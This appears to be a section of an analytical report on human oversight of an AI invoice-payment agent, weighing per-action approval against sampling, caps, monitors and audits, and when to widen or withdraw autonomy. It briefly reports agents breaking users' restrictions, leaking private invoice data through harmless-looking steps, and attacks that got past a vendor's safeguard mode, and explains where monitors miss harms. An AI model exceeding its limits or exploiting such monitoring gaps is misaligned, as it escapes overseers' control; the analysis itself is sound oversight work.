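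Ghanem hypothesizes that at high volume, checking a sample of an agent's work within firm limits will catch more harm than approving each action. He says this would be wrong if approvers kept their catch rate as volume rose. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell over a session, which supports part of the hypothesis, but nobody has compared the two methods directly.

### One $5 million transfer

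Approval looks much better for a rare, irreversible transfer of $5 million. If one such request in 1,000 is fraudulent, the expected loss per unchecked transfer is $5,000. An automated reviewer that misses 17% of frauds would reduce this to $850.

Two accountants could instead each spend an hour on the request, at a total cost of $96, and phone people they already know at the receiving company. Suppose each misses 20% of frauds. If their misses are independent, together they miss 4%, and the expected cost is $200 from missed frauds plus $96 for their time, or $296. If the second accountant catches only half of what the first misses, the expected cost is $596, still less than the reviewer's $850. If the second copies the first, it rises to $1,096, more than the reviewer's. The accountants cost less than the reviewer as long as together they miss fewer than about 15% of frauds.

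The 20% is an assumption, but a cautious one for people who have an hour and can make phone calls. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people with the most informative display missed 24% of unsafe requests, spending about half a minute on each. The firm can check this carefully because the request is rare. Spending two hours on each of the agent's 1,000 daily actions would take 250 people. The case for approval is also stronger than the averages suggest, since a firm that can easily absorb a $2,000 loss may not survive one of $5 million. The firm should also keep the automated reviewer, which costs little and may catch something that both accountants miss.

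Adding approvers doesn't guarantee that their checks are independent. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them nearly $900 million. Three people had checked the transfer, and all three misunderstood the same setting in the payment software. Two approvers are more likely to catch different errors if each records a decision before seeing the other's and they check the request against different sources.

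### Roles for the invoice agent

| Action | Features that decide it | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| Filing a copy | Frequent, cheap, easy to undo | Policy architect sets limits; someone audits a sample |
| Paying a small invoice that matches an order | Frequent and irreversible, but the loss is small and software can check the match | Policy architect sets a daily cap; escalation decision-maker hears blocks |
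| Changing a supplier's bank details | An outsider may have written the request, and a phone call can settle it | Escalation decision-maker |
| Sending $5 million | Rare, irreversible, possibly ruinous | Two approvers |
| Halting payments during a suspected attack | Urgent, easy to undo | Software halts them; monitor investigates |
| Raising the daily cap or replacing the model | Affects every later action | Policy architect |
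| Choosing whether to pay early | Depends on what the firm wants | Strategic partner |

In the table, the monitor has little to do before harm occurs, because a payment can leave within 29 seconds. Hsu and colleagues make the related point that an agent that works without approval but stops safely when something fails may be less dangerous than one that hands over to a person when it is unsure and gets no response.

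### How to tell whether a role is real

A setting that requires approval doesn't prove that anyone reviews the actions. Hsu and colleagues would therefore classify an agent by its approval logs. If the people who are supposed to approve each material step accept everything by reflex, the agent counts as one that handles the whole task and asks for help only when unsure, whatever its settings.

The refusal rate is easy to measure and can show that an approver is failing. Suppose audits show that about 10 actions in 1,000 are harmful, and the accountant refuses 2. Even if both refusals were correct, the accountant would catch only about 20% of the harmful actions. A higher refusal rate is less informative, because the accountant may be refusing the wrong actions.

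Review time works similarly. Someone who approves a change of bank details after two seconds can't have compared the account numbers, but someone who takes two minutes may have been answering the phone. The firm should look at the spread of times, since a few long reviews can raise the average and hide hundreds of instant ones. Hsu and colleagues also count how often approvers edit a proposal, and check whether the screen names the record that will change and the consequence of changing it.

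Planted errors measure the catch rate directly, but a precise figure requires many of them. An accountant who catches 12 of 20 in a month has a measured rate of 60%, with a 95% interval of 39% to 78%. That interval is narrow enough to rule out a rate like the testers' 13.6%, but too wide to tell a good month from a bad one. Ghanem would also test whether reviewers can do the task without the machine, and how often they disagree with it when they record their own view first.

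The handoff matters most for an escalation decision-maker. Hsu and colleagues measure whether the agent asked at the right moment, how soon the person acknowledged the case, how long they took to gain competent control, what information reached them, and what the agent did while it waited. Suppose the agent refers a change to a supplier's bank details at 10:00, the accountant opens the case at 10:02, and by 10:15 she has both account numbers and is on the phone with the supplier. She acknowledged the case in 2 minutes and gained competent control in 15. If the agent paid the new account at 10:05, the handoff failed even though she opened the case quickly.

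A monitor needs drills that time how long it takes to halt an agent. The firm can check a policy architect's rules by sending forbidden requests through the software and seeing whether the rules stop them.

Nobody yet knows which scores distinguish real review from a formality. Hsu and colleagues say their thresholds need field testing, and that firms need safeguards against using the measures to punish staff. An approver who fears a bad score could refuse anything unusual, which would raise the catch rate but leave honest suppliers unpaid.

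### When to widen or withdraw autonomy

A firm should give an agent more autonomy over one type of action at a time. If it wants to raise the limit on unattended payments from $500 to $1,000, it can let the agent make 100 payments in that range while an auditor checks each one soon afterwards. If the auditor finds no harmful payments, the true rate of harm is probably below 3%, so the expected loss is at most about $30 a payment. The firm can then decide whether the time saved is worth that risk, and Ghanem would want it to record who decided.

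Evidence that approvers aren't paying attention is a reason to replace the approval step, but it doesn't show that the agent is safe. A firm that drops approval because "nobody ever refuses anything" still needs a cap, an automated reviewer or an audit.

An agent should lose autonomy after some changes, even if nothing has gone wrong. Hsu and colleagues ordinarily treat evidence about an agent as expired when the agent gains a more consequential type of action, loses an important control, or receives a new model that could change the tested behaviour. In their two worked examples, the evidence expires after a month even if nothing changes.

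Improvements need retesting too. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that got past auto mode, Anthropic strengthened it. On attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The new version is better overall, but worse for a customer whose main danger comes from attacks in that 2%.

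How much evidence the firm needs before it withdraws autonomy depends on the size of the possible loss. For filing, the firm can wait until the error rate passes a threshold, rather than react to one misfiled document. For a large payment to the wrong account, or an attempt to get around a limit, one event is enough. The firm should also withdraw autonomy when the person meant to take over stops answering. It should prepare the reduced setting in advance and apply it only to the affected task, so that a fault in bank changes doesn't stop the filing.

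The firm should be quicker to withdraw an agent's autonomy than to widen it. Checking large payments unnecessarily for a week takes some staff time and annoys a few suppliers, but trusting the agent wrongly for that week could cost the firm millions.

### When harmless steps add up

A firm that matches roles to risk assumes it can rate an action before the agent takes it. Critics have good reason to doubt this, because harmless steps can combine into a harmful result and the ratings can be wrong.

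The agent that copied private invoice rows into a file and later sent the file to an approved auditor took only ordinary steps. Checking the end of a run doesn't solve this. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proves that controlling the risk visible in an agent's final answer doesn't by itself control the risk of the whole run, because a sound answer can follow a harmful step. Other harms never produce a clear incident. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that when institutions repeatedly rely on similar AI recommendations, they may reinforce a bias across many cases.

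The ratings are unreliable as well. Yan had a language model label ten difficult tools ten times each, and five of the tools received different action labels across runs. Sending low-confidence labels to a person only reduced the share of forbidden tools that got past a "never" rule from 14% to 11%, because most of the wrong labels were high-confidence.

The best reply is that a firm can also rate totals, data and whole runs. With a $40,000 daily cap, a thief would need 125 days to steal $5 million in small payments. Software can also track where a file's contents came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this and tested it on 120 of their own cases in which an agent was about to break the user's restrictions. It detected 89.2% of them but missed 13. When the software also blocked what the monitor flagged, the share of harmful effects that one agent carried out fell from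 43.3% to 5.0%, with little disruption to legitimate work.

The monitor also returns a verdict of "unknown" when it has too little evidence to judge an action, and the software blocks those actions as well as the violations. A firm can adopt the same default for actions it can't rate. The invoice agent may have only twenty tools, so a person could label them all by hand in an afternoon and relabel them when they change. Someone should also audit a random sample of the actions rated harmless, since an audit that relies on the ratings to choose what to check will miss harmful actions that were rated harmless.

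The same objection applies to approving every action, because an approver also usually sees one step at a time. Even with a complete log, participants in the study by Hossain and colleagues approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests when the danger was spread across several files. The result was the same with the display that explained the consequences.

The reply is weakest for slow harms that nobody has defined. Suppose the invoice agent learns to pay large suppliers first because they offer bigger discounts, so small suppliers wait an extra week. Every payment is correct and on time under its contract, so no approver, monitor or automated reviewer has a reason to stop one. The strategic partner could notice the pattern in the monthly figures, but only if those figures separate small suppliers from large ones.
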